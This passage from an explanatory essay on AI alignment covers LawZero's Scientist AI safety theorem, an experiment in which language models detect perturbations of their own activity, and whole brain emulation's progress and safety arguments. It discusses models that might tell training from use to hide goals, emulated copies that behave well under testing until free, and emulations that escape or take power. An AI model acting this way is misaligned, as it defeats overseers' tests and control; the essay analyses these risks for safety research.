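LawZero's press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the chance of a dangerous system is extremely small under clearly stated conditions. These include small values of C and R, which nobody can calculate in practice. Tests could find enough dangerous predictors to show that R is large, but failing to find any would not prove that R is small. The theorem also measures danger by the predictions of an ideal Bayesian reasoner, so it offers no protection if that reasoner is misled, for example by hypotheses that contain agents.

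An experiment from LawZero suggests one way a network could behave differently in training. Damiano Fornasiere, Mirko Bronzi and colleagues (2026) disturbed the internal activity of language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models processed a particular sentence. They either switched off some of the activity (dropout, a technique developers have used in training) or added random noise. The models could identify the disturbed sentence, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from examples in the prompt to tell dropout from noise.

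A network might therefore be able to tell from its own activity that it is being trained, even if the questions were identical to the ones it gets in use. The researchers prompted the models to look for the disturbance, and the result does not show that any model uses such a signal to hide a goal. But anyone arguing that a predictor will behave the same way in training and in use has to allow for that possibility.

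Scientist AI makes hidden goals less likely by removing two plausible sources of them, imitation of people and rewards for changing the world. It doesn't avoid the inner alignment problem. Its safety theorem assumes that training won't favour predictors with dangerous goals for some other reason, which is much of what a solution would have to show.

Even that advantage depends on training the system from scratch. The 2025 proposal's short-term plan is to build a guardrail by further training an existing frontier model, which has already learned to imitate people and to earn rewards. Any hidden goals in that model could carry over to the guardrail.

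## How a brain would be emulated, and how far the work has come

Unlike the systems described so far, a whole brain emulation would take its goals from a person. That works only if the copy reproduces both what happens inside the brain and what the person says and does.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) bases its definitions on the difference between simulation and emulation. A simulation only has to match a system's outputs, while an emulation must also produce them through the same internal causes, down to a chosen level of biological detail. The report takes this distinction from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, which set out the requirements for whole brain emulation when the idea was still largely theoretical.

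A language model trained on a person's diary may copy the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but it is a simulation. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, the model will probably make something up. An emulation of the writer would either recall the event or report that it couldn't. The diary contains far less information than the brain that produced it, so models with very different workings could fit it equally well, just as "go right" and "get the coin" both fitted the CoinRun training levels.

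### What a model needs to count as an emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues define a "minimal brain emulation" by the minimum a model must meet on seven scales. Each scale runs from pure simulation to full emulation.

| Feature | Simulation end | Emulation end |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Random or invented connections | A complete connectome with verified synapses |
| Coverage | A small circuit | Neurons from roughly the whole body |
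| Cell types | One kind of neuron | Many kinds, possibly including cells that aren't neurons |
| Plasticity | Nothing changes | Connections strengthen, weaken, grow and disappear |
| Single neurons | Abstract units, as in artificial networks | Neurons divided into compartments |
| Neuromodulation | None | Several chemical systems that affect one another |
| Timing | None, or just "before" and "after" | Microseconds or less |

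A connectome is the map of which neurons connect to which, and through what synapses. Plasticity is the way neurons and synapses change with experience, which is how a brain learns. Neuromodulators are chemicals that alter how neurons respond, for example when an animal is hungry or frightened. Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the brain's neurons.

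A model that meets the minimum is only a candidate. Researchers would still have to measure its accuracy by comparing it with a living brain.

Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote the report, gives a shorter list in *Building Brains on a Computer*. Schons writes that any viable emulation must include a wiring diagram, some non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and the changes in wiring that this activity causes. No existing model has all of these.

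### From a living brain to a wiring diagram

Researchers first record the animal's neurons while it is alive, to find out how the cells behave. In calcium imaging, they alter neurons genetically so that active ones glow, then film them through a microscope. This method can follow about a million neurons at once in a mouse. But the glow usually changes too slowly to reveal individual spikes, the brief electrical pulses that most neurons use to signal. Electrodes can detect every spike, but only from hundreds or a few thousand neurons at a time.

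Mapping the wiring destroys the brain. Technicians preserve it with chemicals, remove it, and cut it into sections that are often tens of nanometres thick. An electron microscope then images each section in enough detail to show individual synapses. Software aligns the images and traces each neuron from one section to the next. People then correct the software's mistakes, such as joining two neurons or splitting one in two.

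Correcting the tracing by hand has been the expensive part. Schons cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and checking the tracing by hand would cost another $7–21 billion. Better software has since reduced the amount of checking needed.

Expansion microscopy offers an alternative to electron microscopes. Researchers fill the tissue with a polymer that swells, which pulls neighbouring structures apart until a light microscope can distinguish them. The effective resolution is

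microscope's own resolution ÷ expansion factor

so a microscope that can separate points 320 nanometres apart can separate points 20 nanometres apart in tissue enlarged 16 times. That is about what a method called LICONN achieved in mouse cortex, where it traced neurons densely. LICONN imaged around a million cubic micrometres in 6.5 hours. At that speed, a single microscope would still need more than 300 years to image a whole mouse brain.

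Another advantage of light microscopes is that researchers can attach coloured labels to particular proteins. Electron microscope images show the shapes of cells but reveal little about the molecules in them. Labels can identify types of synapse and help with tracing. The non-profit E11 Bio makes neurons produce different combinations of 18 proteins. If each protein is either present or absent, there are 2^18 (262,144) combinations. Two fragments with the same combination probably belong to the same neuron, even if a gap separates them. In a test on mouse hippocampus, this method made automatic tracing eight times more accurate than labelling with a single colour.

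Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the full cost of mapping each neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the first worm connectome, published in 1986, to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish.

### Why a connectome does not give function

Once they have a wiring diagram, modellers need equations for the neurons. The simplest common choice is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Incoming spikes push its voltage up or down, and the voltage leaks back towards a resting level between spikes. If it reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. One way to set the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i is

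w_ij = W × s_j × n_ij

where n_ij is the number of synapses from j to i, s_j is +1 if neuron j excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them, and W is a constant for the whole brain. The connectome supplies n_ij. Modellers have to get everything else from somewhere other than the wiring.

Suppose a neuron has 40 synapses from an excitatory neighbour and 28 from an inhibitory one, and its threshold is 10 units above rest. With W set to 1, simultaneous spikes from both neighbours raise the voltage by 40 − 28 = 12, so the neuron fires. But if the inhibitory synapses are really 25% stronger than the excitatory ones, the same connectome produces a rise of only 40 − 35 = 5, and the neuron stays silent.

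A connectome also omits the delay at each synapse and the electrical properties of each cell (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). In one experiment on worms, signals often took different routes from those the wiring predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. The researchers activated neurons with light and recorded the effects on others, covering 23,433 pairs.

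Recordings help fill in the missing values, but different combinations of values can produce similar activity. Switching individual neurons on and off is more informative, because it shows what each neuron causes. Researchers can do this systematically only in small animals. In a mouse, scattered light prevents them from recording single cells more than about 1.5 millimetres deep, so nobody expects to record a whole mammalian brain this way in the foreseeable future. Modellers would therefore have to learn how structure predicts function in small animals and apply the result to larger ones.

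Neuroscientists still disagree about how far this can go. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* describes a model of part of the fly's visual system that accurately predicts which neurons respond to different sights. This suggests that structure reveals something about function, although the model did not rely on wiring alone, because its builders optimized it to detect motion. Flies may also be an unusually favourable case. Mineault notes that their brains differ little from one fly to another and that wiring largely determines what those brains do, whereas much of what mammalian cortex does comes from learning.

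### From 300 neurons to 86 billion

The smallest animals have the most complete data. The figures below are mainly from Zanichelli and colleagues, as of September 2025.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring diagram | Largest recordings of single neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete, for several individuals | About half of all neurons |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections under way | About 80% of the brain, once a second |
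| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³, partly corrected | About a million, twice a second |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³, mostly uncorrected | Very small areas, in patients |

The human sample is less than a millionth of a brain. Researchers have fully corrected the tracing of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

Schons describes an estimate of 600 synapses per neuron as five to ten times too low, which implies 3,000 to 6,000 per neuron and roughly 260 to 520 trillion in a human brain. Images of the whole brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). At $100 per neuron, the wiring diagram would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the full report, shows costs falling towards $1 per neuron by 2030, which would reduce the total to $86 billion.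 However, human neurons are much larger and more complicated than fish neurons, so the price per fish neuron may not apply to them.

#### Worm

The most detailed model of the worm, BAAIWorm (2024), contains 136 of its neurons, fewer than half. Each one has many compartments, and the model includes 14 types of ion channel, the pores that carry electric current through a cell's membrane. The neurons drive a simulated body with 96 muscles, and what the body senses affects the neurons. The model reproduces the zigzag crawl of a worm following a chemical trail, but it leaves out most of what worms do, including learning which smells go with food. No worm model accounts for neuropeptides, small molecules that neurons use to signal to one another, although the worm's genome encodes more than 300 of them.

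Sceptics often ask why nobody has emulated the worm when its wiring has been available since 1986. Schons answers that the worm is very hard to record. Its head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and its body twists into shapes that tracking software can't follow. The best recordings of freely moving worms capture less than a third of the neurons. The explanation is reasonable, but it also confirms that emulation requires more than a wiring diagram.

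#### Larval zebrafish

Fish larvae are transparent, so researchers can film most of the brain at once. One group modelled a circuit of about 3,000 neurons that controls eye position, using the wiring of a single fish. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in 20 other fish. Another model, simZFish, uses a simplified brain circuit and a realistic body to hold its position in moving water, and a robot version can do the same in a real stream.

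Neither model covers the whole brain or reproduces learning, though larvae can learn by five days old. Researchers are collecting better data. A project called ZAPBench recorded the activity of more than 70,000 neurons in one fish for two hours, and work to map the wiring of the same brain is under way. Modellers could then compare wiring and activity in a single brain, which is rarely possible.

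#### Fruit fly

Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) built a model of almost the whole fly brain from a connectome that took 33 person-years to correct. The model has over 127,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses, and uses the leaky integrate-and-fire equations and the formula for connection strength given above. The researchers fitted only one value, W, which they adjusted until stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons made a motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

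They then activated or silenced other neurons in the model and compared the results with recordings and experiments on real flies. Of the model's 164 predictions, mostly about feeding and grooming the antennae, 91% were correct, which is impressive for a model with one adjustable constant. But its neurons are silent unless stimulated, unlike those in a living brain. It also doesn't learn, and it leaves out gap junctions (direct electrical connections between cells) and most effects of neuromodulators.

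In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain announced in *A connectomics milestone* the publication of a complete wiring map of a male fly's central nervous system, the largest brain map so far. It includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which carries commands from the brain to the body.

#### Mouse

Models of the mouse brain cover only parts of it. The Allen Institute for Brain Science modelled a column of visual cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons, surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones. The researchers inferred the wiring from statistics about cell types and adjusted the connections until the firing matched recordings. Independent experiments confirmed some of the model's predictions about the circuit. Researchers later found that the model's electrical currents didn't match real ones, and improved the match by changing connection strengths and adding feedback.

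The Blue Brain Project built a larger model of rat cortex, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. It placed synapses where computer-generated neurons came close together, then removed many of them to match measured densities. Critics object that the resulting model has realistic statistics but not the wiring of any actual animal. That is a serious shortcoming for someone who wants to copy an individual.

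#### Human

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors. The supercomputer took about 10 hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity. The researchers estimated the wiring from one team member's MRI scan, which can't show individual neurons, and used an average of only 600 synapses per neuron. The project showed that computers can run a network of this size, but it did not reproduce the connections that make one person's brain different from another's.

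### The virtual fly of 2026

In March 2026, the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself, and then eats. Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called it the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors", according to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*.

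Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest technical account. The brain is mainly the model by Shiu, who also worked on the virtual fly and co-wrote the 2025 report. The body is NeuroMechFly, an existing model with 87 joints. The program passes signals between the body and the brain every 15 milliseconds. For example, virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae, and activity spreads through the connectome to neurons known to trigger grooming.

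A few of the brain model's output neurons set the virtual fly's direction and speed, and a separate controller, trained to imitate real flies, works out the leg movements. The Eon team compares this to predicting a car's movement from its steering wheel and pedals without modelling the engine. They manually chose how strongly each output neuron affects the body, and they use only a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from a fly's brain. The virtual fly also has a visual system, but Eon describes it as "somewhat 'decorative'" because it has little influence on behaviour.

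On the seven scales, the fly does well on wiring and coverage of the brain. It is further from emulation in how it models neurons, which are simple points without compartments. It does worst on plasticity and neuromodulation. Eon accepts that learning, hormonal changes and internal states are largely missing, so a hungry fly and a full one would respond to sugar the same way. The virtual fly therefore lacks two of the components on Schons's list and is better described as a partial model that uses a real connectome.

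Its lifelike movement is weak evidence that the brain model is accurate. Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed this in *The digital sphinx* with a deliberately absurd experiment, connecting a worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body. They fed signals from the fly's legs to the worm's sensory neurons at random, then used reinforcement learning to train an artificial neural network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The virtual fly walked very much like a real one, although worms have no legs. Only the added network learned, and Brunton and colleagues say that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's brain.

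Eon's fly is less arbitrary than this, because its inputs and outputs are neurons whose roles biologists have tested, and the connectome affects when the fly grooms and feeds. But its walking style comes from the trained controller, so it provides no evidence about the brain. A reviewer of *The digital sphinx* agreed that the paper was a useful response to sensational claims, but thought that it exaggerated the quality of existing connectomes and neglected earlier work on worms.

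More such claims appeared in September 2026, when people used the new male connectome to make virtual flies play video games. Mineault looked for the source code and found that most of the demonstrations he could check did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that appeared to play the rhythm game Beat Saber had been trained on one song, couldn't play others, and made little use of what it saw.

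A more faithful emulation of a fly will need better links between brain and body. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* reports on a connectome, published in June 2026, that traces how the central nervous system interacts with the rest of the body. It suggests that local circuits control much of the fly's behaviour, so a model of the brain alone would miss part of what produces it.

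### Which details a copy needs

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* identifies a lack of experimental data, not computers or algorithms, as the main obstacle to better models. Researchers also don't yet know which data they need. Wiring and electrical activity are clearly important, but researchers are uncertain whether a faithful copy would also need gap junctions, neuropeptides, the supporting cells called glia, or the particular proteins at each synapse.

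Zanichelli and colleagues propose answering this with small animals. Researchers would record an animal's behaviour and neural activity, then map the wiring and molecules of the same individual. They could then build the most detailed model possible and test which parts it can do without. In a simple example, the virtual worm BAAIWorm had trouble moving forward when its developers removed the synapses and gap junctions, or the branches of the neurons.

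How much biological detail a copy needs probably depends on what it has to preserve. Shiu's model predicts feeding responses well without gap junctions or learning, but those responses happen within seconds and are much the same in every fly. A person's goals depend on memories and motives that built up over decades and continue to change. To preserve those goals, a copy would need both the physical traces of past experiences and the plasticity rules by which new experiences alter them, but a model could pass every test of feeding and grooming without either.

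If researchers had to measure one more property at each synapse, a human brain would require hundreds of trillions more measurements. Electron microscopes miss most molecular properties, and preparing the tissue destroys the brain. If one of those properties later turned out to matter, researchers might be unable to measure it in the same person.

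## Why a faithful copy of a person might not need inner alignment

The case for thinking that an emulation could do without inner alignment has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person's values depend on the physical state of their brain.
2. A faithful emulation reproduces whatever those values depend on.
3. The emulation therefore starts with the person's values, and no training process has to instil them.

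Suppose a doctor wouldn't lie to a patient even if nobody could ever find out. A language model trained on her emails might learn only to avoid getting caught. An emulation of her brain wouldn't have to learn her honesty, because technicians could copy whatever in her brain stops her from lying. They could do this without knowing what or where it is, much as someone can photocopy a page in a language they can't read.

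The copy's values would be as hard to read as those of a trained network. Genes and decades of experience shaped them, and the brain stores them in an unknown form, so nobody could look through the scan and find "don't lie". People could check the values only indirectly, by knowing the doctor who was scanned. So if emulation avoids the inner alignment problem, it does so because nobody searches a wide range of candidate systems and keeps one for its behaviour.

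The argument depends mostly on the claim about faithful copying. Values uncontroversially depend on the brain, although the rest of the body also affects what people want. But researchers don't yet know which details a copy needs, and if developers fill gaps in the copy by training, the inner alignment problem comes back. The conclusion also applies only at the moment someone switches the emulation on.

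*Alignment as uploading with more steps* calls a faithful emulation of a particular person, or "upload", an existence proof for alignment. If an upload ran faster than the original person and still cared about the same things, a more capable agent would be aligned with a less capable one. No such upload exists, so the argument is only about what is possible in principle. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue about one of Dalrymple's proposals, describes uploading as appealing in practice because developers could run alignment researchers faster, and an upload might come with a better guarantee of alignment than a language model.

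### Humans and reproductive fitness

People are a standard example of inner alignment failure, so the human brain may seem an odd place to look for a way around the problem. Hubinger and colleagues compare evolution to a training process. Natural selection favored ancestors who left more descendants, and it produced creatures that make plans to get food, sex, status and affection. For most of history, people who pursued those goals also tended to have children. With reliable contraception, people still pursue them but often don't have children, and few of them regard this as a failure.

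This doesn't count against emulation, because an emulation only has to match the person, not maximize its reproductive fitness. If the doctor has chosen not to have children, a copy that felt the same way would be a success.

The comparison does count against repeating the process, because a developer who gave a machine human-like learning rules and then trained it with rewards would be choosing only the rewards and hoping the right values resulted. It also shows that the same motives can lead to very different behaviour in new surroundings. An emulation would live without its old body, perhaps among copies of itself and at many times normal speed, so even a perfect copy of the doctor's motives might not produce the behaviour her friends would expect.

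### Emulation as a platform for building AGI

Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman proposed using emulations to build safe AGI, and Salamon set out the plan in a talk, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*. Both worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from AI.

The argument starts from the premise that emulations would be relatively well understood. People already know roughly what humans are like, so they could design safety measures before the technology arrived. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, an abstract for a 2011 conference, Salamon suggested using existing psychology to choose candidates for emulation and to design institutions that give emulations good incentives.

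Software also allows tests that are impossible with biological people. An operator could repeatedly start an emulated person from the same saved state, see how they respond to different situations, and then give them a carefully limited role.

The most striking part of the proposal concerns time. Suppose one project is ahead of its rivals, as the United States was four years ahead of the next country to build a nuclear bomb. If the project can run its researchers as emulations at a thousand times normal speed, then

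4 years × 1,000 = 4,000 subjective years

in which to work on safety before anyone catches up. At about five times normal speed, the most that *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* considers plausible with current hardware, the same lead would give 20 years.

Faster computers would normally leave researchers less time to notice what an experimental AI was doing. Emulations would speed up along with the computers, so the AI would not seem any faster to them. Salamon's abstract adds that researchers with so much time to think might rely more on theory and less on brute computing power.

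The researchers would have 4,000 years to think, but an experiment that takes a year in the outside world would still take a year, so they could do only four in succession. No human mind has ever lasted 4,000 years, either. The project could replace each copy after a week with a new copy of the original saved state, but that would take about 208,000 shifts, and each copy would know of the earlier work only what previous copies had written down.

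Salamon said that emulation is "not a stable state". If human researchers can design AGI, emulated ones can design it sooner, so she expected a world with emulations to end up with either AGI or a lasting halt to research. Her list of possible end points included totalitarianism, human extinction, and controlled and uncontrolled intelligence explosions. She thought emulation would probably improve the odds of a good outcome, and was least sure whether anyone could make it arrive before other forms of AGI, since the same research contributes to both.

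Emulated researchers would therefore still have to solve or avoid the inner alignment problem in any AGI they built, but they would have more time and would not have to trust an AI whose goals nobody knew.

### Loyal to the original, or good for everyone

A copy can be loyal to its original and still be bad for other people. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* is mainly about loyalty, and it distinguishes a weak claim from a strong one. The weak claim is that a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original, enough to protect her if it became very powerful. The strong claim is that the two can be almost perfectly aligned, with the emulation pursuing what the original wanted on her behalf. The essay presents the weak claim with confidence, but presents the strong one as true of only some people.

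Part of the difficulty is that many human desires refer to the person who has them. Suppose the doctor is copied perfectly. If she mostly wants her hospital to treat patients well, her copy will want the same thing, and the two can work together. If she mostly wants to run the hospital herself, her copy will want to run it too, and the two will be rivals.

Whether the copy is good for everyone else depends on who the original was. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, note that dictators with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits were involved in some of the worst catastrophes in history, and warn about what such people could do with brain emulation. One commenter on the uploading essay described a chief executive who was charming, good with people and almost completely amoral, and also worried about sincere believers who would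 use force to stop anyone from disagreeing with them. A perfectly faithful emulation of that executive or of such a believer could be extremely dangerous.

The usual safeguard is to choose emulations carefully. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) recommends selecting, testing and cultivating early emulations for benevolence. The Center on Long-Term Risk's summary of Althaus and Baumann's article recommends developing measures of malevolence that people can't manipulate, which could be used for screening.

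But choosing a person to copy also means selecting by behaviour. The choosers see how candidates act while colleagues, courts and voters can restrain them, and under those conditions a kind person and a patient, ambitious one may look alike. This is a milder version of the problem with training, because human motives vary much less than the goals a large network could have, and people have a lot of practice at judging one another.

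Emulation would also allow more thorough tests. All copies of a saved state start with the same motives, so testers could put thousands of them through staged situations, observe the software directly, and learn how the saved person would behave. No copy could learn from the tests that others had faced. However, the person would probably have known before the scan that testing was coming. If she had resolved to behave well until she was certain of being free, every copy would share that resolution, and testers could catch her only by convincing a copy that a staged situation was real.

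### Isolation and changing values

An emulation running at a thousand times normal speed would wait almost 17 hours for an answer that takes someone outside a minute to give. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* accepts that an emulation running 10,000 times faster than its surroundings might go insane and turn against its original, but expects any competent project to avoid this. The obvious precautions are comfortable virtual surroundings, companions running at the same speed, and limits on how long an emulation runs without a break, but nobody knows whether they would be enough.

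A sane emulation would change too, as everyone does. A commenter on the same essay expected a faster copy of himself to diverge from him quickly, since his own values had changed over the past ten years. The essay's author replied that people usually endorse the changes in their values. The commenter thought this was mostly a tautology, because the person endorsing the changes already has the new values. He could imagine centuries of change producing a version of himself that he would find horrifying.

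How much an emulation's values would change is unsettled, but it clearly depends on how much subjective time passes. If an emulation runs for a thousand subjective years, evidence about how people's values change between 30 and 80 is of limited use. The essay suggests that strong alignment with the original person would probably weaken eventually under most conditions, because the emulation would have to keep studying her to keep understanding her goals.

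Shulman's remedy is to restore the saved copy. Each copy works for a limited time, agrees to be deleted before its values have had time to drift, and is replaced by another from the same starting point. This keeps values fixed but discards what the copy learned. Developers can save a new version after each important lesson, but each new version has had more experience than the one they tested.

### Great power and competition among copies

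Even a decent person might not stay decent with enormous power. Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who promotes emulation research, asked a workshop whether a lone bad actor might become "a hegemonic god, of sorts" (Wiley 2019, *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*). Someone who was decent before the scan could also become that bad actor. Few candidates for scanning will have held power that nobody could take away, so we can learn little from their records about how they would use it.

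*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* goes further and questions whether a human emulation would be more trustworthy than an AI. It argues that researchers can see much more inside language models and will have spent far more effort aligning and testing them. That effort hasn't yet established what the models want, as the o3 experiments showed. But the memo makes a good point that a person's character in ordinary life is weaker evidence of how their emulation would behave when it can copy itself.

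*Alignment as uploading with more steps* proposes spreading power by emulating more than ten people once the technology has been well tested, and eventually perhaps everyone. It argues that if some turned out to be sociopaths, the others would band together and enforce norms, as people do now. One commenter doubted this, because people with private servers could secretly abuse the emulations on them. He also did not expect governments to keep defending emulations' rights, since emulations on somebody else's computer can't rise up against a government as citizens can.

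Competition among many emulations can change the population's values even if no individual's values change. Shulman describes how owners could save an emulation when it was rested and focused, start a copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. This might multiply the emulation's productivity several times, but only if it were willing to be deleted.

Suppose computer time costs $5 an hour and competition has pushed an ordinary emulation's earnings down to that amount. A group that accepts deletion produces three times as much work per hour, so it can charge a third as much. At that price, the ordinary emulation earns $1.67 an hour and can't pay for its computer time. The emulations that remain are mostly those that don't mind being deleted. Shulman calls such groups superorganisms, meaning sets of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

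Superorganisms might also be more willing to fight. In Shulman's example, a country can destroy its rival with a surprise attack, but retaliation will kill 90% of its own inhabitants. That would be a disaster for people who care about their own survival, but a superorganism could replace its losses from saved copies and might regard such losses as routine.

As a safeguard, Shulman considers a global authority strong enough to limit competition. Powers that didn't trust each other could enforce a treaty through joint inspection teams made up of copies from every side. Operators would regularly restore the inspectors to an earlier state so they couldn't carry military secrets home.

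The same methods could keep a tyranny in power. Shulman accepts that a government staffed by billions of copies of one loyal official could enforce a liberal constitution or permanent totalitarianism. According to Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, digital error correction could preserve stored values almost perfectly for millions or even billions of years. Restoring copies to prevent drift would also stop bad values from improving.

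### Self-modification

Emulations might want to make themselves smarter, and their owners might insist on it. Salamon compares the brain to badly organized code that nobody designed to be easy to improve. People could instead improve it by trial and error, without understanding it. Shulman imagines giving thousands or millions of copies different kinds of education, or altering their software to mimic drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Experimenters would keep the copies that did best on tests as templates for the next round and delete the rest.

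This procedure brings back the inner alignment problem, because it selects minds by their performance. An alteration that improves test scores and also makes the doctor slightly more willing to lie would survive unless one of the tests happened to reveal that willingness. After a hundred rounds, having started with a good person might give little reason to expect the final mind to be good.

A cautious emulation could write software tools instead of modifying its own brain. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* describes this as a kind of growth that preserves alignment. The tools it has in mind are algorithms that work for reasons the emulation understands, not large trained networks. Operators could also make one small change to the emulation at a time and keep the unmodified version to help judge the result.

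Competition makes such caution hard to keep up. A commenter asked what would happen if one company ran only faithful uploads while another gave its minds a working memory of a million items and abandoned anything human that got in the way. The author replied that regulation might put the second company out of business, or that emulations might learn to improve themselves without losing much of their alignment. Regulation would have to be in force before reckless modification became profitable, and the alternative depends on somebody working out such self-improvement in time.

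### What copying and testing might do to a person

The copy might be a person with moral claims of its own, which affects how far anyone should use these safeguards.

The volunteer faces the most immediate harm, because scanning destroys the brain. Whether the volunteer survives as the emulation is a philosophical question. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys someone's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third thought, or leaned towards thinking, that the person survives, and slightly fewer that the person dies. A volunteer could reasonably take either view, but would have to accept the risk of being wrong.

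The treatment of the copies raises further objections. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company that creates an emulation called Emma and makes her safe by testing, deceiving, confining and repeatedly resetting her. They describe ten ways the company might wrong her: creating her for its own purposes, destroying her, making her suffer, deceiving her, brainwashing her, surveilling her, exploiting her, confining her, stunting her abilities, and denying her a political say.

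The company starts from an average of thousands of brains, rather than a copy of one person, and needs millions of subjective years of trial and error to give Emma a coherent mind and acceptable goals. A faithful copy of the doctor wouldn't need that process, so the objections to brainwashing, and to years of confusion and distress during training, apply much less to the copy. The objections to deception, confinement and deletion still apply in full, because these are the methods proposed for testing emulations and keeping their values stable.

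Unlike Emma, the doctor could consent before the scan. But agreeing in general terms that her copies may be deceived is different from a particular copy agreeing to what is happening to it, and a copy might change its mind. Even if every copy is stored instead of deleted, somebody still has to decide when, if ever, to run it again. And if the copies are separate people, a pleasant life for one can't make up for harm to another.

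A company might answer that an unsafe emulation, or a less scrupulous competitor, would be worse. Bradley and Saad point out that if every company reasons this way, together they create the race that they all use as an excuse. They argue that anyone who creates such a mind has to justify a great deal, though they don't claim that ethical treatment is impossible.

Mistreatment could also undermine the safety argument directly. A faithful copy of the doctor would be as honest as she is, but it would also have the same reasons she would to resent being locked up. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* suggests that an emulation forced to work constantly for no reward might try to escape and take back its original's life.

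## Where training returns: gaps in the scan, distilled copies and imitation

The emulated doctor was supposed to be honest because technicians had copied whatever makes the real doctor honest. But a real scan will miss details such as how strong a synapse is or how quickly it changes, and modellers will have to fill in the missing values. They usually do this by adjusting the values until the model reproduces recorded activity or behaviour. This selects a version of the model for what it does, just as gradient descent selects a network, so the inner alignment problem can return. How serious it is depends on how many different versions fit the recordings.

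### Models that agree until conditions change

Consider a neuron that receives signals through one synapse. Its response to each incoming spike is

response = g × w

where w is the strength of the synapse and g is the neuron's sensitivity. Recordings show a response of 6. A model with g = 2 and w = 3 fits them, and so does a model with g = 1 and w = 6. Longer recordings don't help, because only the product affects the response.

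If something frightens the animal and a neuromodulator raises g by 1, the response becomes 3 × 3 = 9 in one model and 2 × 6 = 12 in the other. The calm recordings fit both models, just as the CoinRun levels with the coin next to the wall fit both goals. To choose between the models, researchers would have to measure the synapse itself or record a frightened animal.

A small circuit that controls part of a lobster's stomach shows how many models can fit the same behaviour. Its neurons fire in bursts, in a fixed order that repeats about every one and a half seconds. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated the circuit with three model neurons and seven synapses. They tried five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse, which makes

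5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000

different circuits. They then compared the results with recordings from 99 lobsters.

| What the circuit has to do | Circuits that do it | Share of all circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 20,250,000 | 100% |
| Burst in roughly the right pattern | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| Fall within the lobsters' range on 15 measures of timing | 452,516 | 2.2% |
| Match one chosen circuit to within 10% on all 15 measures | 207, 534 or 633, depending on the circuit chosen | 0.001–0.003% |

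Singling out one of these circuits takes 24.3 bits, where each bit halves the number of candidates. Matching the lobsters on all 15 measures provides only 5.5 bits.

The 452,516 circuits differed widely. They included all 150 combinations of model neurons, and six of the seven synapses could have any strength that Prinz and colleagues tried, including zero. The seventh was almost always weak, as it is in real lobsters, so a circuit's behaviour did give some information about that synapse's strength. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* reports a similar result from another model of the circuit. In a small sample of circuits with closely matched timing, seven of the 15 adjustable values spanned more than 94% of the range allowed.

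Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, question whether a database of simulations can show that real animals have such varied circuits. This is a fair objection to a claim about lobsters, but it matters less for emulation. The worry there is that modellers could fit the wrong circuit without noticing, and the database shows directly that they could.

*Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* gives the general reason. A circuit has many more adjustable properties than its output has independent features, so many different circuits must produce the same output. Disturbing the circuits, for example by injecting current into a neuron, can reveal differences that don't show during ordinary activity.

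### What a wiring diagram settles

Prinz and colleagues let the synapses take any strength, whereas an emulation would start from a connectome. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, examined how much the connectome helps. They trained a student network to reproduce the activity of a simulated teacher network, which represented a brain whose wiring is known. The student had the same wiring as the teacher, but its neurons and synapses could differ in their other properties, as they might in a model built from a scan.

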